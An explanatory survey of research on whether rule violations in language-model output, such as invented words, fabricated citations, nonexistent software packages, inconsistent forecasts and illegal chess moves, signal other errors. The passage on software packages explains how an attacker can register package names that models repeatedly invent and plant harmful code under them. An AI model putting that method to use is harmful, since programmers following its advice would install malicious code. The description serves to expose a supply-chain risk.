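Vision-language models, which combine image recognition with a language model, are replacing older text-recognition software and tend to make mistakes that a dictionary can't catch. In *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, Lee, Ak and colleagues (2026) altered about 5% of the characters in 1,455 English, Chinese and Korean documents and gave images of the pages to 15 systems. In one version, they shuffled the letters inside words, turning "standard" into *sdanartd*, which a faithful transcript would keep.

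When the traditional systems misread a scrambled English word, they never produced the original word. But olmOCR-2-7B produced the original in 59% of its errors on scrambled words, and Qwen3.5-4B did so in 27% of its errors. Gemini 3 Flash never did this, so vision-language models can avoid it.

Other studies found the same tendency. *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-OCR transcribed "Squeaker" as "Square" in a clearly printed sentence. In *Reading or Guessing?*, Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues (2026) found that vision-language models reading old Greek and Arabic books replaced words with real words more often than traditional systems did. Stronger language skills may make this worse. *LinguDistill* (2026) describes a method for restoring a vision model's language ability. The resulting model sometimes turned nonsense text into real words, while a version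 with weaker language skills had read the same text correctly.

The substitutions can matter even when a transcript is very accurate overall. *When Low CER is Not Enough* (Gardella, Mariño and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 recognition models on documents from Uruguay's dictatorship. On the median page, the best vision-language model got 1.7% of characters wrong, compared with 5.7% for the best traditional system. But the vision-language models also made fluent substitutions that altered names or changed the meaning. Some corrected spelling mistakes in the originals, although the researchers had told the models not to if they accepted instructions. The best model corrected the misspelling *avejas* but correctly kept *permamentes*, a non-word that was in the original.

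A low share of non-words is therefore weaker evidence of accuracy for a vision-language model than for a traditional system. None of these studies measured how well the share of non-words predicts a vision-language model's error rate.

Lee and colleagues found that transcription systems made more errors on the rest of a page when it contained impossible words. Scrambling a few words raised Qwen3-VL-4B's error rate on the *unaltered* words to 7.3 times its level on clean pages, compared with 1.2 to 2.7 times for the traditional systems. Since the researchers used the same documents with and without the scrambled words, difficult documents cannot explain the difference. But the impossible words were in the input, and a model that corrects them may leave no sign of them in its transcript.

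### A search for violation detectors inside models

If a model had an internal signal for broken rules, researchers could study how that signal relates to other errors. In *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?*, Hardy and Padó (2026) looked for such a signal in six models, from the small GPT-2 to Qwen3.5 9B. They used pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences that differ in one word. The pairs covered 13 phenomena, such as subject-verb agreement, but not phonotactics.

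They used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into many separate features. For each feature, they calculated how much more active it was on ungrammatical sentences than on their grammatical partners. They then switched off the features with the largest differences and measured how the model's probabilities for the sentences changed. They expected a real violation detector to pass three tests:

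- Switching it off makes ungrammatical sentences more probable, and does so more than switching off random features.
- Switching it off barely changes the probability of grammatical sentences.
- Switching it off favours ungrammatical sentences over grammatical ones, again more than switching off random features.

The six models and 13 phenomena made 78 combinations. The first test succeeded in 61 of them, the second in 19 and the third in 30. All three succeeded in four, and only one of those results, in GPT-2, was statistically significant. Hardy and Padó conclude that the features often carry information about general fluency. However, they note that sparse autoencoders may have missed the right features, or that the signal may be spread over several layers.

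If violations and general fluency share features, an illegal word might be an extreme case of text to which the model assigns low probability. That would be consistent with a link between violations and other errors. But the models only processed these sentences, so the experiment does not test whether the same is true of text they generate.

### Invented words and wrong facts

There appears to be no published study that tests whether text with phonotactic violations contains more factual errors. The available evidence is indirect.

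Some evidence comes from Wikipedia editions in small languages. MIT Technology Review's *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral* reports volunteers' estimates that 40% to 60% of the articles in four African-language editions are uncorrected machine translations. Feedbagel's summary of the same investigation, *AI and Machine Translation Create Error-Ridden Wikipedia Articles in Vulnerable Languages*, describes articles in languages such as Greenlandic with both meaningless words and factual errors. People who did not speak the language had published nearly all of these articles, so neither kind of mistake was likely to be corrected. The reports do not show whether the articles with meaningless words also have the most factual errors. Such articles can also make future checks for invented words less reliable, because a word list compiled from them will include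 those words.

The closest thing to a direct test is a small pilot in which Kapočiūtė-Dzikienė, Bergmanis and Pinnis (2025, *Localizing AI*) asked several models ten questions in Lithuanian, and most of the same models ten in Latvian. Native speakers with linguistic training counted invented words, whether or not the words broke a sound rule, and the researchers also checked whether the answers were right.

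| Model | Language | Invented words per 100 | Right answers out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Lithuanian | 0.31 | 9 |
| GPT-4o | Latvian | 0.56 | 10 |
| Gemma 2 27B | Lithuanian | 0.39 | 9 |
| Gemma 2 27B | Latvian | 1.45 | 8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Lithuanian | 4.28 | 2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Latvian | 3.87 | 3 |
| Lt-Llama 2 7B | Lithuanian | 0 | 5 |
| Lt-Llama 2 13B | Lithuanian | 0 | 4 |

Among the multilingual models in the table, the one that invented the most words also gave the most wrong answers. But the two Lt-Llama models, which had extra training in Lithuanian, invented no words and still got about half of the answers wrong. Extra training in a language can evidently remove invented words without supplying the missing facts. Ten questions are too few for firm conclusions, as Kapočiūtė-Dzikienė and colleagues say. The table also compares whole models, so it can't show whether the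 answers with invented words were the wrong ones.

Factual errors in less-supported languages can also consist entirely of real names. In *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026) asked a 70-billion-parameter Llama model for the capital of Irion County, which is in Texas. It gave the correct answer, Mertzon, in English and German, but answered Albemarle in Hindi, Harbor Beach in Bengali, and Erie, Pennsylvania, in Urdu. The wrong answers are all real places, so neither a phonotactic check nor a list of place names would have flagged them.

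## Do references and software packages that do not exist point to other faults?

In May 2026, arXiv, a free site where scientists post papers before peer review, set a penalty for authors who do not check what a language model wrote for them. 404 Media reports that arXiv will ban these authors for a year and then take their papers only after a reputable peer-reviewed venue has accepted them. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, announced the penalty on X. It applies only when there is "incontrovertible evidence" that nobody checked the output, and he wrote that, given such evidence, "we can't trust anything in the paper". His examples include references to papers that do not exist, a chatbot's offer to revise its own summary, and a note telling the authors to fill in a table with the real numbers from their experiments.

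The reasoning is that authors who let one false item through probably did not check the rest, and that unchecked model output probably contains other errors. Malformed molecules and programs come straight from a model, but in a paper, an author could have removed the false item before readers saw it. The site's code of conduct, which FlowingData (2026) quotes, makes every author fully responsible for a paper's contents, however they were produced.

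Dietterich's examples are not equally strong. A leftover note that the data in a table are only illustrative is direct evidence that the results may be invented. An invented reference casts doubt on the results only if the authors were as careless with their experiments, and many people may be careless only with the bibliography. Xu, Qiu and colleagues surveyed 97 researchers for *GhostCite* (2026), and according to the librarian Aaron Tay, 41.5% of them copy ready-made bibliography entries without checking them.

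Two leading AI conferences disagree about whether a fabricated citation discredits the rest of a paper. ACL rejected more than 100 papers that it had already accepted for 2026, on the grounds that a fabricated citation compromises the integrity of the whole document. After a report of invented references in about 1% of NeurIPS 2025 papers, the NeurIPS board said that the content of those papers was not necessarily invalid (Goldman, 2026, *NeurIPS, one of the world’s top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers*). An author may, for example, have described a real paper to a model and asked for a formatted reference.

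### Counting invented references

In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. The papers came from the preprint sites arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, and from PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical articles. A program extracted the title from each reference, looked for a similar one in two large databases, and found a match for 95.1%. Many of the others were web pages or titles that the program had misread. A language model removed the non-academic items, leaving 2.33% unmatched, and a second attempt at reading the titles reduced this to 1.54%. The researchers then searched Google Scholar for the rest.

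Some references fail such a search for ordinary reasons, and did so before chatbots existed. The share of references with no match was fairly stable until late 2022 and then rose. Zhao and colleagues treated the earlier level as the normal error rate and counted only the excess as invented. By August 2025 the excess was between 0.21% and 1.91% of references, depending on the site, and they estimate that 146,932 references were invented in 2025. This method estimates a rate for a large collection, but it can't show whether a particular reference is invented.

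### What arXiv's rejections show

Zhao and colleagues also obtained 30,981 manuscripts that arXiv's moderators had rejected as unsuitable. By August 2025, 2.2% of the references in these manuscripts were invented, 4.5 times the rate in accepted ones.

This supports Dietterich less than it seems to. Moderators use automated screening tools, and some may have rejected manuscripts because they noticed the invented references. Moderators also decide whether a manuscript belongs on the site, not whether its results are correct. Inexperience could also explain both the invented references and the rejections. On arXiv, the last authors on papers with invented references had 62% fewer earlier publications than those on similar papers, and newcomers may be more likely both to submit unsuitable work and to trust a chatbot's references.

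Despite the higher rate in rejected manuscripts, 78.8% of invented references were in manuscripts that the moderators accepted, because arXiv accepts far more manuscripts than it rejects. If both figures describe the same period, rejected manuscripts contained about 6% of all references and 21% of the invented ones.

Most affected papers contained only a few nonexistent references. On arXiv, the share of papers in which some references, but no more than a tenth, were unmatched grew by 3.6 percentage points over the study period, while the share with at least half unmatched grew by only 0.1 points. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) describes a similar audit of biomedical papers, led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University, in which 91% of the affected papers had only one or two invented references.

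A low count of invented references might mean that the model played only a small part in the paper. When Xu and colleagues asked 13 models for citations, the share invented ranged from 14% to 95%, depending on the model. Even at the lowest rate, a model that supplied all 40 references in a paper would invent about six. But a model that searches the web may invent fewer, and the authors may have removed the obvious fakes. Edward Tian, whose company GPTZero found the NeurIPS cases, told Goldman that about half of the affected papers were probably AI-generated or relied heavily on AI.

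These figures show that invented references are more common in some kinds of manuscript, and that in most papers containing them, the other references can be found. The figures do not measure errors in methods or results.

### Errors that come together in a reference list

References have several parts that can be checked separately, so they offer a small test of whether errors share a cause. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, all with web search, the title and first author or authors of 931 real papers and asked for complete references. The models got 83.6% of the fields right, such as authors, year and journal, and 50.9% of the references were entirely correct. If errors in different fields had been independent, only about 23% of the references would have been entirely correct,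 so the errors were concentrated in some of them.

Rao and Callison-Burch found two patterns of failure. Sometimes the author, title and venue were all wrong together, as if the model had substituted another paper, which suggests a shared cause. In other cases only one field was wrong, which looks like an isolated error. Accuracy was 27.7 percentage points lower for recent papers than for popular ones, so the difficulty of unfamiliar papers explains at least part of why errors cluster.

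Studies of published papers also find several errors per invented reference, though this is partly due to how they chose and labelled the cases. In *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, Ansari (2026) classified 100 invented references that GPTZero found at NeurIPS and concluded that every one was wrong in more than one way. But Ansari's procedure gave each reference both a primary and a secondary type of failure. The most common pair was a wholly invented reference and a plausible invented title, which is close to counting the same fault twice.

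In *Testing Our Foundations*, Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2027) confirmed 30 invented references in computing education papers. Thirteen matched no real work, and 17 combined a real title with false details, including at least some false authors in every case. But when a title matched a record in the publisher's database, the researchers looked further only if the listed authors seemed wrong, so they would have missed most references with the right authors but a false journal or year.

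Invented references also cluster within papers. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, searched 17,842 papers from ACL and two related conferences for references that matched nothing in several databases, then checked these suspects by hand. Of the papers with one suspect reference, 5% contained an invented one. Of those with four, 61% contained at least one, compared with the 20% or so we would expect if each suspect had the same independent chance of being invented.

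*Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026), an audit of 50 survey papers about language models, provides the best evidence that an invented reference is a sign of other kinds of errors in the same list. It found 13 invented references, 11 of them in two papers. One of these two also had the most real references with a wrong identifier, such as a link to a different article. Six of its 194 references had this error, about eight times the rate in the other 49 papers. The second of the two papers had the most titles that only partly matched a database record, but this is less informative because that category included most of the audit's invented references. This pattern appears in only two papers and concerns only references.

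Zhao and colleagues found that the *valid* references in affected papers were by more productive and more influential researchers than the references in papers from the same month and subfield with equally long reference lists. Invented references had the same bias. When their supposed authors were real people, those people had published 69% more papers than researchers cited in comparable real references. This suggests that models also chose some of the valid references. However, citing a famous researcher isn't an error, and newcomers may do it more often without any help from a model. The comparison did not account for this because it did not match papers by author experience.

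### Do the same papers have other faults?

No published study appears to compare errors in methods or results between papers with and without invented references. Peer review gives some indirect evidence. Sakai and colleagues found at least one suspect reference in about 30% of the public submissions to the February 2025 review round, which fed into ACL 2025, and in about 18% of the papers published at ACL 2025. Reviewers may therefore have rejected such papers more often. But only a sixth of submissions were public. Also, about nine in ten published papers with a suspect reference had no confirmed invented one, so the difference may reflect untidy bibliographies more than invented references. Sakai and colleagues did not assess the quality of the affected papers.

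Ansari notes that some submissions to the AI conference ICLR contained invented references and still received scores of 8 out of 10 from reviewers. This could mean that the research was sound, or that the reviewers missed other problems too. In the survey by Xu and colleagues, 77% of reviewers did not check references thoroughly.

A journal's standing is also a weak predictor of invented references. Zhao and colleagues found higher rates in the 10% of biomedical journals with the least impact and lower rates in the 10% with the most, but no steady trend in between.

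Retractions are no better as a measure of other errors. Tay mentions a machine-learning book that Springer Nature retracted after failing to verify 25 of its 46 references. The references were the reason for the retraction, so counting the retraction as a separate fault would be circular. The absence of a retraction is also weak evidence that a paper is otherwise sound, since publishers had taken no action on more than 98% of the affected papers in Topaz's audit.

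The organisers of ICLR say that extensive or careless use of language models often produces false claims and misrepresentations as well as invented references. They report seeing many such submissions but give no figures. A fair test would match papers containing invented references with others by similarly experienced authors in the same field, then have experts check the methods and results without seeing the reference lists.

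### Objections to the ban

Some scholars consider a one-year ban too harsh for a first offence, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026). Anna Abalkina, who studies research integrity, replies that the ban mainly targets paper mills (businesses that produce papers for sale) and that authors can appeal.

Reese Richardson, another research-integrity specialist, doubts that arXiv can enforce the rule. If thousands of manuscripts a year contain invented references, staff would have to judge each case and handle the appeals. Punishing only a few authors would be less work, but then most careless authors would have little to fear.

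Another objection is that some references matter more than others. David Resnik of the US National Institutes of Health told Retraction Watch that the response should depend on how much the reference supports the results. Topaz agrees, and favours correction when one or two invented references are incidental. Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, two former editors of medical journals, would retract any paper with an invented reference. They argue that authors are responsible for the whole paper and that retractions might make others check more carefully.

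Authors can also pick up an invented reference without using a model. Sakai and colleagues found a Google Scholar entry for an ACL 2024 paper that does not exist, and published papers have cited it. An author could have imported the entry into a reference manager in good faith. Sakai and colleagues agree that such an author failed to consult the original, but they oppose penalties and prefer tools that warn authors before submission. It makes no difference to the ACL organisers whether a person or a model wrote the reference.

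Much of this debate is about deterrence, and a ban might make authors more careful even if most of the affected papers had sound results. There is much less evidence for Dietterich's separate claim that nothing in such a paper can be trusted. The mildest form of that claim is reasonable, because readers rely on authors to have checked what readers cannot check themselves. An invented reference gives readers less reason to believe those checks were done, even if it does not show that anything else is wrong.

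### False alarms and false passes

A reference must be confirmed as invented before anyone can draw conclusions from it. İlter's audit corrects his own earlier one, which reported that 17% of references in the same 50 papers could not be found. The true rate of invented references was about 0.14%. None of the 939 items that the first program labelled as phantoms was an invented reference. The program read references from PDF files, where spaces often disappear, so it sometimes joined a valid identifier to the words after it. It also treated fragments of tables as references and found no references at all in 16 papers.

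Databases have gaps and errors too. Of the 326 references that İlter reviewed by hand, 19 were real academic works missing from the indexes, and 79 were items such as blog posts and theses. Denny and colleagues confirmed only 30 of their 464 suspects. In a related check of references whose authors looked wrong, the largest group was correct references that the publisher's database had garbled. Human mistakes, such as leaving out a co-author, were also common. ICLR's checker flagged papers whose foreign-language titles the authors had translated into English, so at least three people reviewed every flagged submission.

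Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, tested five checking tools on 104 references from three documents. They had checked the references by hand and found 71 sound and 33 with problems, ranging from wrong authors to works they could not trace. The likelihood ratio here measures how well a flag identifies a faulty reference, not how well it predicts errors in the rest of the document.

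| Tool | Faulty references flagged | Sound references flagged | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheckIfExist | 31 of 33 | 34 of 71 | 2.0 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 of 33 | 20 of 71 | 1.9 |
| Hallucinator | 29 of 33 | 28 of 71 | 2.2 |
| HalRef | 24 of 33 | 53 of 71 | 1.0 |
| RefChecker | 32 of 33 | 36 of 71 | 1.9 |

With a ratio of 2.2 and the low rate that İlter found, a flag would raise the chance that a reference is invented from 0.14% to only about 0.3%, so a person would still have to check the reference.

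The same tools can also miss invented references. Two of the 13 in İlter's audit gave the correct arXiv number of a real paper but false authors and an altered title, so the link led to a real paper on the right subject. A search by title alone, like the one Zhao and colleagues used, would probably pass all 17 of Denny's references with real titles and false authors.

A real reference can still fail to support the sentence that cites it. Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research ethics at Northwestern University, told Retraction Watch that inaccurate or biased citations are a bigger problem than invented ones and much harder to detect. Some academic search tools rarely invent references because ordinary code checks each citation against the papers they retrieved. Tay examined 100 references from two of these tools, Consensus and Undermind, and found none invented, but that does not show that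 the tools described the papers correctly.

### Software packages that do not exist

Programmers install packages of ready-made code by name from public indexes, such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Models sometimes recommend packages that do not exist. In *We Have a Package for You!* (2024), Joseph Spracklen and colleagues had 16 models generate 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code. On average, at least 5.2% of the packages that commercial models named and 21.7% of those that open models named did not exist. The models are all old now, so these rates are a poor guide to current ones.

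Many of the invented names were predictable. When the researchers repeated prompts that had produced them, 43% of the names reappeared in all ten attempts. An attacker can exploit this by asking a model common programming questions, collecting the names that nobody has registered, and uploading harmful code under one of them. Programmers who install that package on the model's advice will then install the harmful code.

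Registering the name also defeats the check. Before an attacker does so, the installation fails with an error message and does no harm. Afterwards, the model's answer is the same, but the lookup succeeds because the package exists. Similarly, a lookup can succeed for a paper that does not exist if Google Scholar lists it, and this requires no attacker.

Security researcher Bar Lanyado noticed that models often recommended a Python package called `huggingface-cli`, which did not exist. He registered the name with an empty, harmless package, and people downloaded it more than 30,000 times in three months. An attacker could have done the same with a malicious package. A safer check than looking up the name in a public index would also consider the package's age, who maintains it, and whether established projects use it. This would raise false alarms for new packages, and even the simple lookup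 would wrongly reject a company's private ones.

As with papers, nobody seems to have published a measurement of whether programs with invented packages contain more mistakes elsewhere. A fair test would require repairing the name first, as with programs that do not compile. Lanyado's example suggests that some repairs would be easy. The `huggingface-cli` command was real, but it came with a package called `huggingface_hub`, so the rest of the model's instructions could have been correct. If no package does what the model describes, changing the name will not help, because every line that relies on the package is also wrong.

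A made-up name that appears in ten out of ten attempts is unlikely to be an accident of sampling, so the model probably has a stable tendency to produce it. That tendency could still be narrow, as when Gemini 2.0 Flash leaves out imports, and may be weak evidence of how well the model handled the rest of the program.

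## Do models that break fewer rules give better answers?

Researchers need repairs, matched controls or expert graders to test whether an invented package or a clashing ligand tends to occur with other mistakes. Comparing whole models takes much less work because each model has one violation rate and one accuracy score. A researcher can test a dozen models and check whether the two measures are correlated.

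### Forecasts that contradict each other

Suppose a model gives 60% to an event and 50% to its opposite. As with the share-price forecasts, a bettor who sells a ticket paying $1 on each outcome at those odds collects $1.10, pays out $1 and is certain to gain 10 cents.

Accuracy has to be measured separately. The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between forecasts and outcomes, counting an outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A 60% forecast scores 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it does not, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

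The contradiction itself reduces accuracy only slightly. Suppose a model gives a 60% chance that an event will happen and a 50% chance that it won't. Changing these forecasts to 55% and 45% makes them consistent and improves their average Brier score by 0.0025, whether or not the event happens. If inconsistent models are less accurate by much more than this, there must be another reason.

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) tested eight models, all now old, some both with and without step-by-step reasoning. The study used 242 questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold, and another 1,000 that a program wrote from news articles. All the outcomes were known by September 2024. A language model turned the questions into sets of logically related ones, and the models answered each question separately.

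The researchers checked ten rules and measured violations in two ways. The first measure was the profit a bettor could guarantee. The second was statistical and compared the forecasts with those of a consistent forecaster whose answers contain some random noise. The table gives the correlation between violations and Brier scores across forecasters, with the profit measure first. A positive number means that less consistent forecasters tended to be less accurate.

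| Rule | Forecasting sites | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92, 0.87 | 0.71, 0.69 |
| The same rule for three events | 0.78, 0.71 | 0.75, 0.69 |
| P(A and B) stays within the limits set by P(A) and P(B) | 0.68, 0.72 | 0.54, 0.71 |
| P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B but not A) | 0.20, 0.67 | 0.63, 0.77 |
| An event and its opposite sum to 1 | 0.60, 0.67 | −0.36, −0.13 |
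| Two wordings of a question get the same answer | 0.57, 0.61 | 0.13, 0.24 |
| An event is no likelier than something it implies | 0.51, 0.52 | 0.21, 0.30 |
| Law of total probability | 0.20, 0.77 | −0.11, 0.06 |
| P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B) | 0.20, 0.25 | 0.02, 0.06 |
| P(A or B) stays within the limits set by P(A) and P(B) | 0.14, 0.24 | −0.24, −0.31 |
| All ten together | 0.62, 0.85 | 0.49, 0.66 |

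The two rules about conditional probability predicted accuracy best overall. The simplest rule, about an event and its opposite, did not predict accuracy on the news questions, where the forecasters that broke it more were, if anything, slightly more accurate.

Some rules are easy to satisfy without knowing anything. Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster who answers 50% to every question passes several of the checks. This forecaster passes seven of the ten, failing only the two conditional rules and the "B but not A" rule, which are three of the four best predictors on the news questions.

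The highest correlations probably overstate the link, because the best of ten checks will look good partly by luck. The sample of forecasters was also small, and several were versions of the same model.

Later work supports a link between consistency and accuracy but suggests that it matters less than the correlations imply. Andrews and Sarkar compared 15 newer models on forecasts of stock returns and found a rank correlation of 0.91 between guaranteed profit and Brier score. The least consistent model allowed about 100 times as much profit as the most consistent one, but Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. Of the 105 pairs of models, 101 differed clearly in consistency and only 32 in accuracy. The training data for some models may also have included the outcomes, which would distort their measured accuracy but not their measured consistency.

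A model's consistency also depends on the prompt. GPT-OSS-120B became almost perfectly consistent when Andrews and Sarkar asked about all 14 possible events in one prompt. It became less consistent when the prompt mentioned that the user's phone battery was at 70%.

The simplest checks may no longer help rank models, because nearly every model passes them or all models fail them about equally often. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), most models did extremely well on two of these checks. In *OptimismBench* (2026), five models broke a rule about combined events in 0% to 10% of English tests, and broke the rule that a larger dose should not have a smaller effect in 28% to 33%.

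### Making forecasts consistent

Paleka and colleagues tested whether removing inconsistencies from GPT-4o mini's forecasts would make them more accurate. They adjusted the forecasts until a bettor could no longer exploit them. The forecasts became more consistent on the rules used for the adjustment, but not reliably more accurate.

In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test on 1,587 questions, using GPT-5.1 with web search. They generated related questions for each one, collected forecasts for all of them, and compared several ways of removing contradictions between the forecasts.

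| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in violations |
|---|---|---|
| Move forecasts to the nearest consistent values | −2.8% | −100% |
| Ask a language model to reconcile them | +4.0% | −100% |
| Average ten forecasts of each question | −6.6% | −42% to −53% |
| Train a model to reconcile them using the forecaster's reasoning | −9.3% | −83% to −86% |

Both methods that removed every violation were less accurate than the two that left some. The trained model's advantage came mostly from reading the forecaster's reasoning. Without that reasoning, the improvement in Brier score was only 2.7%.

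Averaging reduces violations without enforcing the rules, because it makes each forecast less noisy. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) cites a similar result, in which training a model on the outcomes of its forecasts also made it more consistent, although the training did not aim at consistency. Better forecasting therefore seems to make forecasts more consistent, but enforcing the rules directly adds little accuracy.

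### Illegal moves and playing strength

Chess suits this question because a program can list every legal move in a position, and strong chess engines can grade the move a model chooses. But violation rates are comparable only within one game. *SPIN-Bench* (2025) found that illegal moves were more common in chess than in simpler games such as tic-tac-toe.

Many chess tests have the same scoring problem as tests of programs that do not compile. *Mixture of Masters* (2026) says that in Kaggle's Game Arena, a model forfeits the game if it fails four times to give a legal move. Under this rule, models that make more illegal moves will win less often, however good their other moves are.

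In *LLM CHESS*, Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025) had 44 models play 30 games each against an opponent that moved at random. The models could ask for a list of legal moves, but they lost if they kept giving illegal moves or invalid commands. The 15 models trained to reason at length before answering lost 24% of their games this way and won 45%. The other 29 models lost 72% this way and won less than 1%.

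Based on the published figures, the reasoning models won about 60% of games and the others about 2.5% when games lost through such errors are excluded, so scoring alone does not explain the difference between the groups. The pattern is much less consistent across individual models.

| Model | Games lost through rule errors | Games won | Share won of the remaining games |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (medium) | 0% | 100% | 100% |
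| GPT-4o | 0% | 3% | 3% |
| Qwen2.5-Max | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| o3-mini (low) | 37% | 10% | 16% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 60% | 23% | 58% |

Three of these models never lost through a rule error, but their win rates ranged from 0% to 100%. Qwen2.5-Max drew 97% of its games against an opponent with no strategy. DeepSeek-R1 lost most of its games through errors but won more than half of the rest.

Figures in *ChessArena* (2025) also suggest that the relation disappears once illegal moves are rare. Seed-Coder-8B-Chess, which received a list of legal moves, made no illegal moves, but only 26% of its moves were among the best available. OpenAI's o3 had no list and made illegal moves 1.6% of the time, but 79% of its moves were among the best. About half of o3's replies in that test were unreadable, so its formatting was a poor indicator of how well it played.

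For another model, Doubao-Seed-1.6-Thinking, the list of legal moves cut illegal moves from 8.7% to 0.3%, but the share of top moves stayed at 51.4%. Training can have the same result. In *The Weight of Silence* (2026), training raised a model's share of legal moves from 38% to 61%, but the model still found the best move only 9% to 10% of the time.

Newer models play far better than most of these. None of the 13 in the published version of *ChessArena* (2026) could beat Maia-1100, an engine that plays like a human amateur. By October 2026, *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) estimated ratings of 2071 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 2201 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, on a scale where the median grandmaster has 2730. There seem to be no comparable figures on how the illegal moves that such strong models still make relate to their strength.

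### Legal turns on an impossible map

A model can follow the rules while encoding very little about the situation. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a game like Connect Four, in which players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a player who chooses columns at random, without looking at the board, will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

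Their main experiment used taxi rides in Manhattan. They turned routes between intersections into lists of directions and trained models from scratch to predict the next turn. Some models learned from shortest routes and others from random walks through the streets. Nearly 100% of the predicted turns were legal, meaning a street led that way. The model trained on shortest routes also found the shortest route between two new points 97% of the time.

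If a model has learned the street map, it should allow the same continuations after any two routes that reach the same intersection. On a test of this, where a perfect score is 1, the model trained on shortest routes scored 0.10 and the one trained on random walks scored 0.50. The map implied by the random-walk model's routes had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that do not exist.

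Vafa and colleagues tested whether a few local errors could have produced such a map. They took correct routes, added random errors at the model's own error rate, and drew a map from the results. This map was much closer to the real one. Chance therefore does not explain how badly the model's few illegal turns fitted together, and the pattern of these turns was more informative than their number.

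The practical harm became clear when the researchers added detours. At each step, they had a fixed probability of replacing the model's turn with a random legal one, and the model then continued from there. The table shows the share of routes that were still valid.

| Training routes | No detours | 1% chance per turn | 10% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% |

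The shortest routes in the training data averaged about 40 steps. With a 1% chance of a detour at each step, about a third of such routes would include one, so most of the routes with detours must have failed. Before the detours, the two models were equally good at producing valid routes, and the violation rate didn't show which of them would handle detours.

The same happened with the board game Othello. A model trained on championship games and one trained on artificial games did about equally well on the usual tests of legality. When the researchers forced unexpected moves, the model trained on artificial games continued almost perfectly, while the one trained on championship games failed immediately. Varied training data seems to have helped in both cases.

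These were small models trained on a single task, but Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, found a similar weakness in general-purpose models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6. They tested the models on well-known chess positions, positions reached by random moves, and positions made by scattering pieces over the board. Every model made many more illegal moves as the positions became less familiar, although the rules stayed the same.

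The quality of play fell too. On the scattered positions, models using little or no reasoning did no better than a player choosing legal moves at random. Some of that decline comes from the illegal moves themselves, because Pleiss and colleagues scored an illegal move as badly as being checkmated. But the rise in illegal moves is clear evidence that unfamiliar input causes violations, as the shared-cause explanation requires.

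### Good models and good answers

Rule-breaking and errors can be correlated across models entirely because of differences in general ability, just as they can be correlated across questions entirely because of differences in difficulty. If a weak model breaks a rule in 10% of its answers and gets 50% wrong, while a strong model breaks it in 1% and gets 10% wrong, someone could use the violation rates to choose the better model. But if each model breaks the rule equally often in its right and wrong answers, a violation doesn't make a particular answer from that model more likely to be wrong.

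Paleka and colleagues accept that general ability explains part of their result. For comparison, they measured how well error rates on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, correlated with the Brier score. The correlation was 0.55 on the forecasting sites and 0.38 on the news questions. The best consistency checks correlated considerably more strongly with it, so they may detect something more specific than general ability. However, MMLU only roughly measures the abilities that forecasting requires.

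A violation may also mean different things in different models. In the repaired TypeScript programs, for example, type errors were a stronger warning in weak models than in strong ones. Evidence about single answers therefore has to come from comparing answers from the same model.

*Latent Coherence* tested seven recent models. Each gave a probability directly, and then the parts from which the law of total probability gives a second estimate. Models with a larger average gap between the two estimates tended to have a larger average error in their direct answers (rank correlation about 0.85). Within each model, questions with larger gaps also tended to have larger errors, with correlations between 0.40 and 0.62. Direct answers with a large gap had 2.2 to 4.8 times the average error of those with a small gap.

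Arithmetic explains some of this, because if two estimates are far apart, at least one must be far from the truth. Difficulty probably contributes too, since the models were almost exact on simple calculations and much less consistent on claims with several linked parts.

The same law was one of the worst checks for ranking forecasters on Paleka's news questions. The tasks were very different, but a check that ranks models badly may still pick out a model's weaker answers.

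Even then, the user has to decide which estimate to believe, and the better choice depends on the model. When the gap was large, Gemini 3.8 Flash's direct answer was further from the truth than the second estimate 64% of the time. For Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, the second estimate had the larger average error.

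## How does constrained decoding prevent violations, and what happens to the errors?

In the chess tests, adding a list of legal moves to the prompt removed nearly all of one model's illegal moves but left its share of top moves unchanged. Constrained decoding is stricter, because the software blocks every illegal token before the model can write it. An output that would have contained a violation may instead be correct, valid but wrong, or unfinished.

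### One step of generation

Suppose a model is filling in a form in JSON and has written `{"age": `. The *schema*, which lists the fields and the type of value each one takes, requires a whole number here. The software then goes through five steps:

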